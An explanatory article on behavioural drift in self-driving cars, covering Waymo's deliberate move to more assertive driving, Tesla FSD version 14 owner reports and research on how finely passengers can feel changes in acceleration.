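# Changes in the driving style of self-driving cars: what long-term riders notice and how to measure behavioural drift

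## How a self-driving car's behaviour can change after launch

Software steers, brakes and accelerates a self-driving car, using cameras and other sensors to track its surroundings. Companies keep changing that software after the cars enter service. A passenger who uses the same service in March and again in September may find that the cars pull out sooner, brake later or leave more room. Sometimes the company intended the difference, and sometimes it is an unplanned side effect of a software change. The driving can also change while the software stays the same, because the roads, maps or traffic have changed.

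Two kinds of system are called self-driving cars. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, runs robotaxis, which are taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo reported that it had about 3,000 of them in February 2026, giving over 400,000 rides a week. Engineers class this as Level 4 automation, meaning that nobody on board has to be ready to take over. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo call it "rider only" operation in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025). Tesla sells car owners a Level 2 driver-assistance system, which steers and brakes, but the owner must watch the road, step in when necessary and take responsibility for the driving.

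Human supervision can limit what anyone learns about a change in behaviour. A robotaxi rider sits through whatever the software does, but when a Tesla owner dislikes the start of a manoeuvre and brakes, nobody finds out how the software would have finished it. Waymo makes a similar point in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), arguing that human supervisors may unconsciously smooth over novel situations. Waymo uses this to claim that improving a driver-assistance system is the wrong route to full autonomy. It has a commercial interest in that claim, but the observation about supervision does not depend on it.

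### From sensors to steering

Engineers usually divide the driving task into perception, prediction and planning. Perception turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, such as where the lanes run, whether a cyclist is ahead and whether the light is red. Prediction estimates what other road users will do over the next few seconds. Planning sets a path and a speed, together called a trajectory, and the car's controls carry it out while the process repeats with new readings.

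The driving policy is the software that decides what the car does next, given what the system perceives and predicts. Engineers can write a policy as explicit rules, or they can train a neural network to make the decisions, which is called a learned policy. Training adjusts the network's weights, a very large set of numbers that its choices depend on, until its driving scores well. Engineers don't have to specify how large a gap the car should leave. The gap depends on the training examples and the scoring, so a change to either can alter it even if no engineer intended that.

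*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes Waymo's version of the chain. One component fuses camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data for quick reactions. Another, trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle in the road ahead. Both feed a decoder that predicts other road users' behaviour and generates trajectories for the car. A separate validation layer checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. The parts exchange learned internal signals as well as readable descriptions of objects and lanes, and training can adjust them together, so they are not fully separate.

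Most of the learning takes place in simulation, where the policy receives rewards and penalties for its actions. Another model, which Waymo calls the Critic, searches the fleet's driving logs for poor behaviour. The company generates better alternatives, trains on them, tests the result in simulation and deploys it after a safety review. On this account, a car's weights stay fixed between releases, so it does not learn from its trips while it is on the street. Waymo has tuned the Critic to detect danger and lawbreaking, but also to assess how smoothly the car takes a turn and how comfortable the braking feels. Somebody has to decide what counts as comfortable, and that decision is one source of the car's driving style.

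People can also influence a driverless car's behaviour through remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere advise the car when its software cannot resolve a situation with enough confidence. An agent may, for instance, propose a path, which the software evaluates while staying in control, according to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024). Agents do not watch the cars continuously. About 70 were on duty worldwide at any one time in February 2026, and Waymo says that the software can reject their advice. The safety specialist Philip Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, disputes that such staff are plainly not drivers. He suggests that a car could count as Level 2 during a request for help, which lasts a few tens of seconds.

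A pause that a rider blames on timid software may be the car waiting for a response from remote staff. Outsiders cannot tell how common this is. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies for its *Remote Assistance Investigation Report*, and all seven refused to answer. Tesla did tell the inquiry that its remote staff can go beyond giving advice and take control of a vehicle, driving it at up to 10 miles per hour.

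### How a release reaches the fleet

A release is a version of the driving software that the company puts on its fleet, usually on a few cars first. Before releasing a version, Waymo reviews it against twelve criteria, which Favarò and colleagues set out. The criteria include the predicted rate of collisions, compliance with the rules of the road, and "impeded progress", which covers improper stops, strandings and slowings. Reviewers combine test data on the new version with road data from earlier releases, partly to find regressions, which are things that the earlier version did properly and the new version does not.

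None of the twelve criteria covers comfort or driving style in its own right. Waymo also tracks other indicators, including measures that engineers compare between releases to confirm that a change moved performance in the intended direction. Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets, so an outsider cannot tell how large a shift in braking, for example, would delay a release.

A safety board that approves a release also decides in which conditions it may drive (denser fog, for example), how many miles the fleet may cover, how to divide those miles among cities and how quickly to roll out the new version. Extra monitoring in the first phase shows whether the cars perform as predicted in the review.

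A recall filing gives a rare view of when software updates reach self-driving cars. In the United States, a recall is a formal safety-defect filing, and the remedy for a software defect is often an update. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the company did not broadly deploy its 20 August 2025 release until mid-September. On 30 October it decided to issue a hotfix, an urgent correction outside the normal schedule, for how its cars behaved around stopped school buses. The hotfix reached the affected vehicles in stages between 5 and 17 November, in a release that also included other changes to behaviour near school buses.

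Two passengers riding on the same day can therefore be in cars with different software. A software release date is also a poor guide to when a given rider first rode in a car running that release.

### Style, safety and the law

Driving style is how a policy consistently drives when several actions are acceptable, including which gaps it takes, how closely it follows, how sharply it brakes and how readily it goes first. Style overlaps with safety and obedience to traffic law but is distinct from both, as the example of a delivery truck stopped on a street with a double yellow line shows.

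In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Katherine Bindley, *Wall Street Journal*, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, describes a car stuck behind a truck on a road with a double line. The driver should not cross the line, but should not obstruct traffic either. Ludwick said that a human would go round the truck, and that Waymo's cars now do the same.

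Suppose one policy waits behind the truck and another goes round. Waiting obeys the rule about the line but blocks the street, and going round does the reverse. Which choice is safer depends on the traffic and the view ahead. Crossing into an empty lane with a long view ahead carries little risk, but doing so with an oncoming car close by could cause a head-on crash. Two policies that both go round safely can still differ in style, such as how long they wait before pulling out, how much clear road they require and how near they pass to the truck.

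Under Waymo's own review criteria, going round the truck improves the figures for impeded progress, may count against the car under the rules of the road, and may leave the predicted collision rate unchanged. So counting line crossings alone would not show whether the fleet had become more dangerous.

### How a fixed policy can drive differently

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, write the chain from sensors to action as a = π(p(o)). The sensors deliver an observation o, the perception model p turns it into an internal representation, and the policy π turns that representation into an action a. Even if every weight in π is frozen, the action can still change because p or o can change.

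Take a car waiting to turn across traffic, with invented numbers throughout. The policy pulls out if the next oncoming car is at least 4.8 seconds away. That car is 60 metres off, and the perception software estimates its speed at 12 metres per second, which makes 5.0 seconds: the robotaxi goes. After an update, the perception software puts the speed of the same car at 13 metres per second, which makes 4.6 seconds, and the robotaxi waits. A regular rider would call the car more cautious, although nobody has touched the policy. (A learned policy contains no such explicit threshold, but its choices can tip in the same way.)

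Li and colleagues tested a severe form of this in a driving simulator. Their car had to turn right at a junction without signals and merge into dense traffic, on a route of about 300 metres. Its driving score combined the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions, rule violations and lane departures. The car scored 98.58 with the perception model used to train its driving policy. The score fell to 34.91 when they substituted a perception model that had the same design, sensors and training data and differed only in the random numbers from which its training began. With a different arrangement of sensors, it fell to 15.31. Adding a small translation layer between the new perception model and the old policy raised the scores to 98.51 and 91.19 respectively, which suggests that the policy could still drive well but the new models encoded its input in a way it had not been trained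 on.

The size of those falls does not carry over to robotaxis. The experiment used one traffic scenario and a policy chosen partly for its sensitivity to such mismatches. Waymo also reviews hardware and software together as one configuration. A collapse on that scale would be hard to miss before release, but a slight shift in estimated speeds or distances could get through more easily, and a rider might notice it as a change in driving style.

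### Causes that a rider might notice

The most obvious cause is a deliberate change to the driving policy. For example, Ludwick told Bindley that Waymo was trying to make its cars "confidently assertive".

A change to another component can unintentionally have the same effect. Waymo told NHTSA that its August 2025 release changed how the software predicts the intentions of other road users, and that some cars that had stopped for a school bus then set off too early.

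Changes to maps, sensors and vehicles can also affect how a car drives. Waymo uses its detailed maps as an input alongside its sensors and updates them continuously, so a car may approach a familiar junction differently because the map has changed. When Waymo recalled software that might let a car drive into standing water on faster roads, its interim remedy was to tighten the weather limits on operation and update the maps. NHTSA (2026) recorded that all affected vehicles had this remedy by 20 April 2026. The same planned stop may feel different in a new vehicle model because its weight, brakes and suspension are different. Favarò and colleagues note that a new sensor suite or base vehicle can prompt an additional review.

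New roads and cities change what the car has to do. Waymo began driverless freeway rides in California in November 2025, paused freeway service in May 2026 and resumed it in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways after they entered construction zones. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. A Phoenix rider whose commute moved from the freeway to city streets that month would have encountered more junctions, stops and pedestrians, even if the software had stayed the same.

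Remote assistance can change too. On 20 December 2025 a power failure put out traffic signals across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped and caused traffic jams, as Bloomberg reported in *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). The software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes sends a request to a person for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo announced that it was revising the confirmation procedure, which dated from its early deployment, and giving the cars information about outages so that they could cross such junctions "more decisively". A rider at a dark signal some weeks later might have noticed a bolder car, partly because the software no longer had to request confirmation.

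Finally, traffic itself changes. A car that keeps a constant following distance will brake more often if other drivers cut in more often, for example around roadworks or once local drivers have learned that robotaxis give way.

### Jumps and slow movement

Behavioural drift is a change over time in what the deployed system does in the same kind of situation, especially one that nobody intended. It is different from a change in exposure, which is how much and what kind of driving the cars do. The Phoenix commuter's new route is a change in exposure, whereas a car that now waits for a longer gap at the same junction, in similar traffic, has drifted. The two are sometimes hard to separate. If local drivers become pushier, for example, it is partly a matter of judgement whether the robotaxi still faces the same kind of situation.

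A car's driving behaviour can change suddenly, when it receives a new release, or gradually, as map revisions accumulate or sensors age while the driving policy stays the same. Staged deployment can make a sudden change look gradual, because the fleet average shifts over weeks even though each car changes on a single day. In an invented example, the old version brakes hard 10 times per 1,000 miles and the new one 14 times. The fleet average is 11 when the new version drives a quarter of the fleet's miles, 12 when it drives half, and 14 when the rollout is complete.

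## What riders and companies said about driving style in 2025 and 2026

Most of what the public knows about changes in driving style comes from press interviews and owners' posts. Some of it comes from the companies, which know what they meant to change but also have a product to sell, and some from expert riders who know what to look for. The rest consists of individual people's accounts of one or more drives. These anecdotes can show that a car did something, but not how often cars do it.

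Before robotaxi services existed, people already complained that self-driving cars were too timid. In July 2015, Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, said its cars were "a little more cautious than they need to be". Fortune (2015) reported later that year that Google was redesigning its prototypes to drive more like people by cutting corners, creeping forward at stop signs and pausing less often. The project later became Waymo, so the company's aim was already ten years old when it began to talk about assertiveness in 2025.

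### Waymo's cars in 2025

In June 2025 SFist, a San Francisco news site, summarised a *San Francisco Chronicle* article about riding in Waymo's cars with William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco. At a crosswalk, their car began to move when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing. SFist remarked that most human drivers do this, even if it is technically against the rules. Riggs told the *Chronicle* that he was seeing "a lot more anticipation and assertiveness from the vehicles".

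Riggs had studied the cars for years and had apparently been documenting the changes, so this counts as an expert observation, but most readers got few details of it. Neither SFist nor Highways News' *Driverless taxis “beginning to react like humans” in San Francisco* gives the car's speed, its distance from the pedestrian or the number of crosswalks where Riggs had seen the same thing. Highways News, which took the story from the *Daily Mail*, interpreted the movement as impatience. The distance matters because a car creeping forward would frighten most people if they were one step from its bumper, but not if they were two lanes away.

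David Margines, Waymo's director of product management, confirmed that the change was deliberate. He said engineers had been testing different behaviours to get passengers to their destinations a little sooner. Waymo had thought it might have to choose between obeying traffic law strictly and shortening journeys, but Margines said no such trade-off appeared. He told the *Chronicle* that "being an assertive driver means that you're more predictable", because the car does what other people on the road expect.

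Margines also said that the new behaviour had made the cars safer, citing company data that SFist had not seen. Highways News describes one example he gave, in which another car swerved into the path of a Waymo that was crossing an intersection with the right of way. The Waymo braked, avoided a crash and sounded its horn. The example shows that the Waymo reacted quickly, but not that assertive cars have fewer collisions than deferential ones, since a car that had waited might never have needed to brake.

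Most of the people quoted in Bindley's *Wall Street Journal* report of 2 December 2025 were ordinary San Franciscans. Jennifer Jeffries had spent nearly 3,000 minutes (about 50 hours) in Waymos since May 2024. She used to avoid them for trips downtown because they were not agile enough. One had left her stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She now takes them downtown without a problem and finds they manoeuvre as well as an Uber driver, maybe better. But she said they pass closer to other cars than a human driver would, sometimes close enough to startle her.

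Jeffries's account is an anecdote, though a fairly strong one. She had ridden in the same city before and after the change, and she altered her habits because of it. She also reported both a benefit and a drawback, which someone merely repeating a story about better or worse cars would be less likely to do. The account's main weakness is that she dated the change only as "until recently", so nobody could match it to a particular release.

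Other people in the report saw the cars from outside:

- Marc Schreiber was on a crosswalk in front of a Waymo, which started to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of it. He concluded on the spot that the company had made the programming more aggressive.
- Sophia Yen followed two Waymos through a two-lane tunnel in September 2025 and watched them change lanes at the same moment. She had never seen anyone change lanes there.
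- Scott Smithmatungol, a police sergeant in San Bruno, saw a Waymo make a U-turn in front of a no-U-turn sign. He and his partner pulled it over, and a Waymo operator apologised through the car's speaker and promised to look into it.
- Cossette Drossler passed on a friend's story of a "California stop", in which the car slowed at an intersection without coming to a halt. She had not seen it herself.

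Schreiber's experience resembles the rolling start that Riggs saw six months earlier, which makes both reports more credible. A police officer witnessed the U-turn, but linking it to assertiveness is a guess. A car could turn illegally because its software missed the sign or because a map was wrong, and an older release might have made the same mistake.

A few days later, in NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, Bindley gave the clearest description of an ordinary change in style. She said that a Waymo used to always let the other driver go when both cars reached a four-way stop together, but one that arrives first is now more likely to take its turn. She added that "some of them, at least" drive this way. The cars could differ if they receive new software at different times, but two cars with the same release can also behave differently because the traffic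 around them differs.

### What Waymo confirmed and what it left open

Chris Ludwick, the Waymo senior product director who described the cars as "confidently assertive", told Bindley that they had to drive this way for the service to grow in San Francisco, especially because the city gets so busy. He would not comment on specific incidents of rule-breaking.

| Question | Waymo's answer | What remains open |
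|---|---|---|
| Did Waymo make its cars more assertive on purpose? | Yes, according to both Margines and Ludwick | Which releases did it, and by how much |
| Will a car cross a double yellow line? | Yes, to get round a stopped delivery truck | How much clear road the car requires first |
| Did Waymo set out to make its cars bend the rules? | No, as Bindley relayed its answer on NPR | Whether rewarding progress in training has that effect anyway |
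| Do the cars roll through stop signs? | Waymo designs them to come to a full stop | Whether any car has failed to do so |
| Why did particular cars break particular rules? | Ludwick declined to discuss it | What the company found when it looked into the San Bruno turn |

Waymo's answer about stop signs and Drossler's story could both be true, since Waymo was describing the cars' design rather than their behaviour, and a learned policy may do things its engineers never intended. Waymo could settle the matter by publishing the share of stop signs at which its cars reach zero speed, which it should be able to compute from its own logs.

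After the December power failure, Waymo promised more decisive driving at dark signals, but that promise covered only one unusual situation. The company does not appear to have made a public statement about assertiveness in general since Bindley's report. Its November 2026 comments to the press, which *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes from Gizmodo, were about two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over intersections where people direct traffic by hand. So nobody outside the company knows whether it has kept making its cars bolder, stopped, or made them more cautious in some situations.

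### What riders and columnists said in 2026

Not all accounts from 2026 describe bolder driving. In March, SFist observed that Waymo's software had become somewhat more aggressive and human-like, but that the cars were still very cautious around crosswalks when pedestrians were near. This seems inconsistent with the rolling start of 2025. However, it was a journalist's passing remark, and the discrepancy may only reflect different streets or days. Waymo may also have changed the behaviour in the meantime.

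The same article describes how extreme caution around pedestrians can affect passengers. In January, Doug Fulop and two companions sat in a Waymo for six minutes while a man punched at its windows. The car would not move with a person so close, and Waymo's support staff told them to stay inside. It drove away when the man stepped back far enough. Fulop stopped using the service at night. He was complaining that the car yielded too much, but the same behaviour protects a pedestrian who steps in front of it.

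In Dallas that month, a frequent passenger named Sushi Mellen told CBS News that he had ridden in Los Angeles, San Francisco and elsewhere and had never felt unsafe (*Riders share views on Waymo safety after viral incident videos*). His remark describes how the cars feel to him but doesn't compare an earlier period with a later one. Many press interviews have this limit. They don't show whether the driving style changed, because a rider can like or dislike both the old style and the new.

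In May 2026, five months after Bindley's report, readers quoted in Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) were still describing hesitant cars. Remington P. had watched a Waymo hold up a junction for a whole traffic light cycle because it would not drive through a floating plastic bag. John S. asked why the cars often slow to 10 miles per hour on Market Street between Castro and 15th for no apparent reason. Stephen R., by contrast, said a Waymo would have hit him on his bicycle had he been less alert. Sarah G. S. expected to panic on a freeway ride to Daly City but felt safe.

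These accounts are compatible. A company can make its cars quicker to take their turn at a four-way stop without changing how they respond to a plastic bag, because the bag may be a perception problem, in which case greater assertiveness won't help until the software recognises that the bag is harmless. "More assertive" may therefore describe only some situations. John S.'s question is the most useful contribution of the four because it names a stretch of road and a speed, which anyone with a stopwatch could check before and after an update. He also objected to such anecdotes in general, arguing that they lack essential context without a rate per ride or per mile.

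His objection applies to the largest collection of complaints from that year. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that drew on police reports, lawsuits, city complaints and videos. CNN found hundreds of alleged incidents, including failures to yield to pedestrians. San Francisco residents described close calls with cyclists, schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users. Waymo replied that such incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. The total is weak evidence of a change in driving style, because complaints rise as a fleet grows even if every car drives as before. CNN's collection also includes incidents on flooded streets and in construction zones, where the fault may have nothing to do with assertiveness.

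The account closest to Bindley's came in June from a Los Angeles Times columnist. She was riding through Venice Beach at rush hour when her Waymo nudged into bumper-to-bumper traffic on Pacific Avenue to turn left, annoying the drivers around it. She called it "a real jerk move". She also knew about Waymo's plan to make its cars assertive and presented the episode as an example of it. A rider who had not heard of the plan might have blamed the same manoeuvre on heavy traffic. The next section discusses how much such knowledge affects what riders notice.

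### The argument over assertive driving

Waymo changed its cars' driving style mainly because a car that always gives way can block everyone else. Ludwick said that overly passive cars become disruptive. Jeffries's wait behind the furniture delivery is a small example, since a human driver would probably have gone round. The problem grows with the fleet, because several hundred hesitant cars can slow traffic across a district rather than at a single junction.

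Critics can answer that timid driving is only one cause of blocked streets. The jams during the December power failure, for example, came partly from a backlog of requests to remote staff. A company can therefore clear some blockages without making its cars take smaller gaps or pass closer to people. This argument doesn't apply when a car is stuck behind a double-parked one, because somebody still has to decide whether to pull out.

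Margines's argument about predictability has some support from the early years. Fortune reported that human drivers had run into the back of Google's cars in 12 of their 16 minor accidents, and said this was possibly because the cars were overcautious. A driver who expects the car in front to go has less time to react if it stops. Twelve collisions are few, however, and nobody can say how many a bolder car would have avoided without knowing how often human drivers are rear-ended in the same traffic.

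Predictability also depends on what other people have learned to expect. Schreiber was taken aback at the crosswalk because the car did not behave like the Waymos he knew. Bindley described the older Waymos as always letting the other driver go first, which makes a car very easy to predict for anyone who has encountered it a few times. The human-like style may suit a visitor who has never seen a robotaxi, but people who see the cars daily have to relearn how they behave. This difficulty should fade as they get used to the new style, unless the company keeps changing it.

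Passengers and pedestrians worry most about the loss of safety margin. A car that passes closer or starts sooner leaves less room for mistakes by the car or anyone else. Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, argued that more human-like driving undermines the safety record that had been the main case for robotaxis. MotorBiscuit, a motoring site, took the other side, arguing that a self-driving car can pass between obstacles more safely than a person can, and so may speed up traffic for everyone.

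MotorBiscuit gave this as an opinion, but it is plausible for stationary objects. Lidar measures the distance to a parked car far more precisely than the human eye does, so a robotaxi may be able to pass closer at the same risk of scraping it. Precision helps less with sudden hazards. Every sensor may miss a driver about to open a door or a child behind a van, and the width of the gap then decides how bad the outcome is. Jeffries's discomfort also matters in itself, even if every close pass she sat through was safe.

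Waymo answers safety objections with crash figures. It told Bindley that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) describes an independent insurance-industry study that also found fewer crashes. Both results compare Waymo with human drivers, so they don't show whether the assertive software is safer than the deferential software it replaced. A fleet could become somewhat riskier and still be far safer than human drivers.

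The other objection is that assertive cars bend traffic law. Ludwick replied that the rules of the road can conflict. That is a fair answer for his example of the stopped delivery truck, but it does not cover most of the complaints. Nothing in Smithmatungol's account suggests that another rule required the U-turn. Bindley reported that a car in Pacific Heights changed lanes without signalling, and leaving out the signal has no benefit that would justify it. Waymo could still say that these were errors and not part of its plan. If so, it would help to know whether they became more frequent after the plan began.

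The two sides are partly arguing about different manoeuvres. A car that takes its turn at a four-way stop breaks no rule and need not get closer to anyone, so a critic concerned with safety margins and the law has little reason to object. A rolling start at an occupied crosswalk saves a second or two but leaves less margin and complies less fully with the law. Waymo uses one phrase for all of these manoeuvres, which makes its programme hard to assess as a whole. An assessment would have to consider each manoeuvre separately.

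### Tesla owners on version 14

Tesla owners usually know which software version their car is running, and robotaxi riders generally do not, so owners' reports are easier to tie to a release. Owners also supervise the system, and their complaints mix how the car drove with how much work it was to correct. Tesla sells the system as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Version 14 began reaching customers in October 2025 and was the first major update in a year, according to Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 disappoints with hallucinations, brake stabbing, and speeding*.

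One change was clearly deliberate. Aregay's *A Tesla Cybertruck Owner Says, “FSD Drives Well In The City”* explained that Tesla had removed the setting owners had used to adjust the car's speed. Owners could now choose only a speed profile, from Sloth and Chill through Standard to Hurry and Mad Max, and the car worked out the speed. An owner who found the old version a little fast could turn the speed down and leave it there. The same owner now has to switch profiles or intervene, and will notice the car's own driving style much more.

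Owners disagreed about what the profiles did. Erik Moore, who drives a Cybertruck in a small town in Alaska, wrote that version 14 was excellent in a city but drove "like a city person" where he lived. He found that any profile faster than Sloth sped up too much, while Sloth might drop below the limit. He said he had to take over several times per mile. Scott Trisco, also in a small town, called his experience the exact opposite. His car drove about 5 miles per hour under the limit in Sloth, at the limit in Chill and about 5 over in Standard. If the profiles respond to surrounding traffic and to the speed limit the car is using, both men could be describing the same software accurately.

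Aregay's *Tesla Owners Say The New “Sentient” FSD V14 Feels Like a Major Step Backward* collects complaints about version 14.1.3 from a Facebook group. An owner named Ng used to use FSD for all of his roughly 100 miles a day, but now used it for only a fifth of them. Tuan Q. Pham said that the new Standard profile felt like version 13's Hurry, changing lanes aggressively and exceeding the speed limit to keep up with traffic. Comparing versions by profile can therefore mislead. If Tesla moved the label "Standard" to a faster setting, an owner who stays on Standard will feel a large change, even though the policy may still be able to do everything it could before.

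Others in the group complained of faults that no profile could explain. Tedra Morrison's car started and stopped six to eight times during a right turn, and it swerved to avoid skid marks on the interstate at more than 70 miles per hour. Julia Lynne also reported a swerve at a skid mark. Two specific reports of the same fault are better evidence than a dozen statements that the new version is terrible. But both came from the same discussion, and a thread that begins with a complaint attracts other people with complaints. Electrek reported a similar pattern of rapid braking and releasing, which owners called "brake stabbing". It also reported that cars pulled over, apparently because they mistook other vehicles' turn signals for emergency lights.

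By February 2026 some owners had version 14.2.2.5. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14.2.2.5 might be the most confusing release ever* describes about three weeks in which the reviewer used it for nearly every mile. He found that the speed profiles behaved drastically differently with each new version. In an earlier release even the Mad Max profile had often driven below the speed limit, but in this one it never did. The car also slowed for a school zone and for a deer beside the road, which he had not seen it do before. Three times it signalled in the opposite direction to its route.

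The reviewer's best evidence of change comes from a sharp right-hand bend on the way to a charging station, where a driveway opens at the start of the curve. The car began to signal right while following the road there only with the new version. The place and the driver were the same and the behaviour is easy to recognise, so this is close to a small before-and-after comparison, though he did not say how many times he drove the bend with each version. His observations about deer and school zones are weaker evidence, because he usually took over in school zones himself and had not previously met a deer while using the system.

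### The left turn in version 14.3.1

Later in 2026, testers reported conflicting results for version 14.3.1 on unprotected left turns, in which a car crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow. Tesla Oracle's *FSD v14.3.1 (2026.2.9.7)* reported that one owner had posted a video of his car taking such a turn too wide and fixing on the centre line. He considered this a regression from earlier versions, and some other owners described the same fault. Chuck Cook, a tester in Jacksonville, Florida, posted a video of the same version taking a difficult unprotected left turn precisely. Tesla Oracle noted no odd behaviour in Cook's extensive testing.

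Both videos can be genuine, in which case they would show that version 14.3.1 takes some left turns badly and others well, as every earlier version probably did. Establishing a regression would require a record of the earlier version in comparable conditions, to show that it failed less often or handled a particular junction better. The first owner's comparison is based on his experience of previous versions. Cook's turn is at a different junction, so the software could fail every time at the first owner's junction and still succeed every time at Cook's.

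The existence of either video is weak evidence of whether the new version is better or worse, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the old version took 2 in every 100 unprotected left turns too wide and the new one takes only 1 in 100. If 5,000 owners each make ten such turns in the first week, the new version will produce about 500 wide turns. If drivers post videos of just 1% of those, five videos of a "regression" will appear online even though the update halved the fault rate. Now suppose the new version instead takes 10 in 100 turns too wide. A tester who films five turns still has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of seeing no wide turns.

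The complaints can still help an engineer decide which measurement to take and at which kind of junction, because several owners described the same specific fault, a wide path along the centre line. They would also refute a claim that the fault never occurs, provided the car was running version 14.3.1 and the driver was not steering. But an owner deciding whether to install the update cannot use them to judge how likely the fault is. After eight days, only about 1% of Tesla's North American fleet had the version, and Tesla had given version 14.3 first to experienced testers and video makers, who may not drive on typical roads or in a typical way.

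Tesla claims in its release notes that it reduced "unnecessary lane biasing and minor tailgating", improved the training stage in which the network learns from rewards, and improved reaction time by 20%. The notes give no figures for driving style, and an owner cannot tell from them how following distance changed or whether work on lane position could have affected left turns.

Praise needs the same caution. Sawyer Merritt, who posts widely followed reports on Tesla, found that version 14.3.1 steered round a couple of potholes, but he was unsure whether it was only copying the car in front. His doubt was sensible, since Tesla's notes listed pothole avoidance among improvements still to come. Drivers trying a new version can easily mistake an ordinary manoeuvre for a new ability.

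### The missing measurement

There appears to be no public before-and-after measurement of driving style for Waymo's or Tesla's cars. Waymo says it has made its cars more assertive, but it has not published how much their accepted gaps, passing distances or waiting times changed. Riggs's records might help if he publishes them with counts and places. Tesla owners have posted many videos, but nobody seems to have used them to compare the same manoeuvre at the same places under two software versions.

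In autumn 2025, Electrek reported crowdsourced data from owners who had logged a little over 4,000 miles on version 14 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. They averaged 732 miles between critical disengagements, when the driver takes over to avoid danger, compared with about 400 on version 13. That appears to be a large improvement, yet many owners were complaining at the time that the car had become worse to ride in. Both can be true, because a car can need fewer urgent takeovers and still often brake jerkily.

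The improvement is also uncertain, because an average of 732 miles over that distance implies only about six disengagements. With so few, and allowing for chance alone, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 340 to 2,000 miles, a range that includes the old figure of 400. Electrek called the dataset far from perfect but the best available, since Tesla releases no such data itself.

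## How well riders can tell that a car drives differently

Without a before-and-after measurement, the public argument about changed driving rests largely on what riders say they felt. The reliability of these reports depends partly on how small a difference riders can detect and whether their judgement shifts while the car stays the same. Researchers have measured the smallest differences people can feel in some detail, but they know much less about how a regular rider's judgement shifts over months.

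### The smallest difference a passenger can feel

Passengers feel acceleration when a car speeds up or brakes. Engineers measure it in metres per second squared (m/s²), and at 1 m/s² the car's speed changes by a little over 2 miles per hour every second. Passengers also feel jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Stamping on the brake pedal produces more jerk than squeezing it.

Psychologists call the smallest change a person can detect the just-noticeable difference. In *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator*, Lilljebjörn, Kharrazi and colleagues (2026) measured it with ten professionals who assess how heavy trucks drive, one of whom dropped out with simulator sickness. Each expert felt pairs of full-throttle starts on a straight, empty, simulated highway. The first start always peaked at 1.4 m/s². The second was 4% to 12% stronger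 or weaker, and the expert had to say which.

The team defined the just-noticeable difference as roughly the change that a person judges correctly three times in four. It averaged 5.4%, or about 0.08 m/s², and ranged from 1.7% for the most sensitive expert to 8.6% for the least sensitive. Part of that range is probably noise, because each expert judged only 20 pairs under each of three simulator settings, and the team later considered that too few.

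Earlier simulator experiments reviewed by Lilljebjörn and colleagues gave similar results. In one, the threshold was 0.071 m/s² for a start at about 1.4 m/s² and 0.132 m/s² for one at 4.3 m/s². The harder the car accelerates, the bigger a change has to be before riders feel it.

*Can you feel the difference?* (Müller, Hajek and colleagues, 2013) tested 16 people on the road in a car whose acceleration the researchers could change within seconds. It found thresholds of about 0.1 m/s² for acceleration and about 1 m/s³ for jerk. These figures are less certain than they look, because Lilljebjörn and colleagues object that the procedure converged on the level at which people answer correctly half the time, the same rate as guessing between two answers.

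Suppose a new release brakes for a familiar stop sign at 1.5 m/s² instead of 1.4 (invented numbers). Most of the truck experts would have noticed that 7% change in back-to-back trials. A robotaxi rider has to compare today's stop with a memory of last month's, in different traffic and perhaps while talking to someone. None of these experiments tested comparisons like that, so their thresholds are best read as the minimum change a rider would need to notice a difference.

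Memory distorts the comparison even over a few seconds. For eight of the nine experts, the second of two identical starts would have felt stronger, and on average it had to be 1.9% weaker to feel as strong as the first. Lilljebjörn and colleagues suggest that the impression of the first start fades before the second begins.

### Which movements passengers dislike

A passenger may feel a difference without minding it. *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment at Delft University of Technology in which 23 staff and students sat in a moving simulator with their eyes closed. Each felt 136 short pushes in four directions and rated the discomfort of each push against a reference push scored as 100. Afterwards they wrote down which numbers they would call "excellent", "so-so", "terrible" and so on. The table gives the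 strongest push, in m/s², that a typical participant would still have described with each word. A backward push is roughly what braking feels like.

| Verdict | Forward | Backward | Sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Good | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| So-so | 1.23 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| Bad | 1.89 | 1.79 | 1.64 |
| Very bad | 2.12 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

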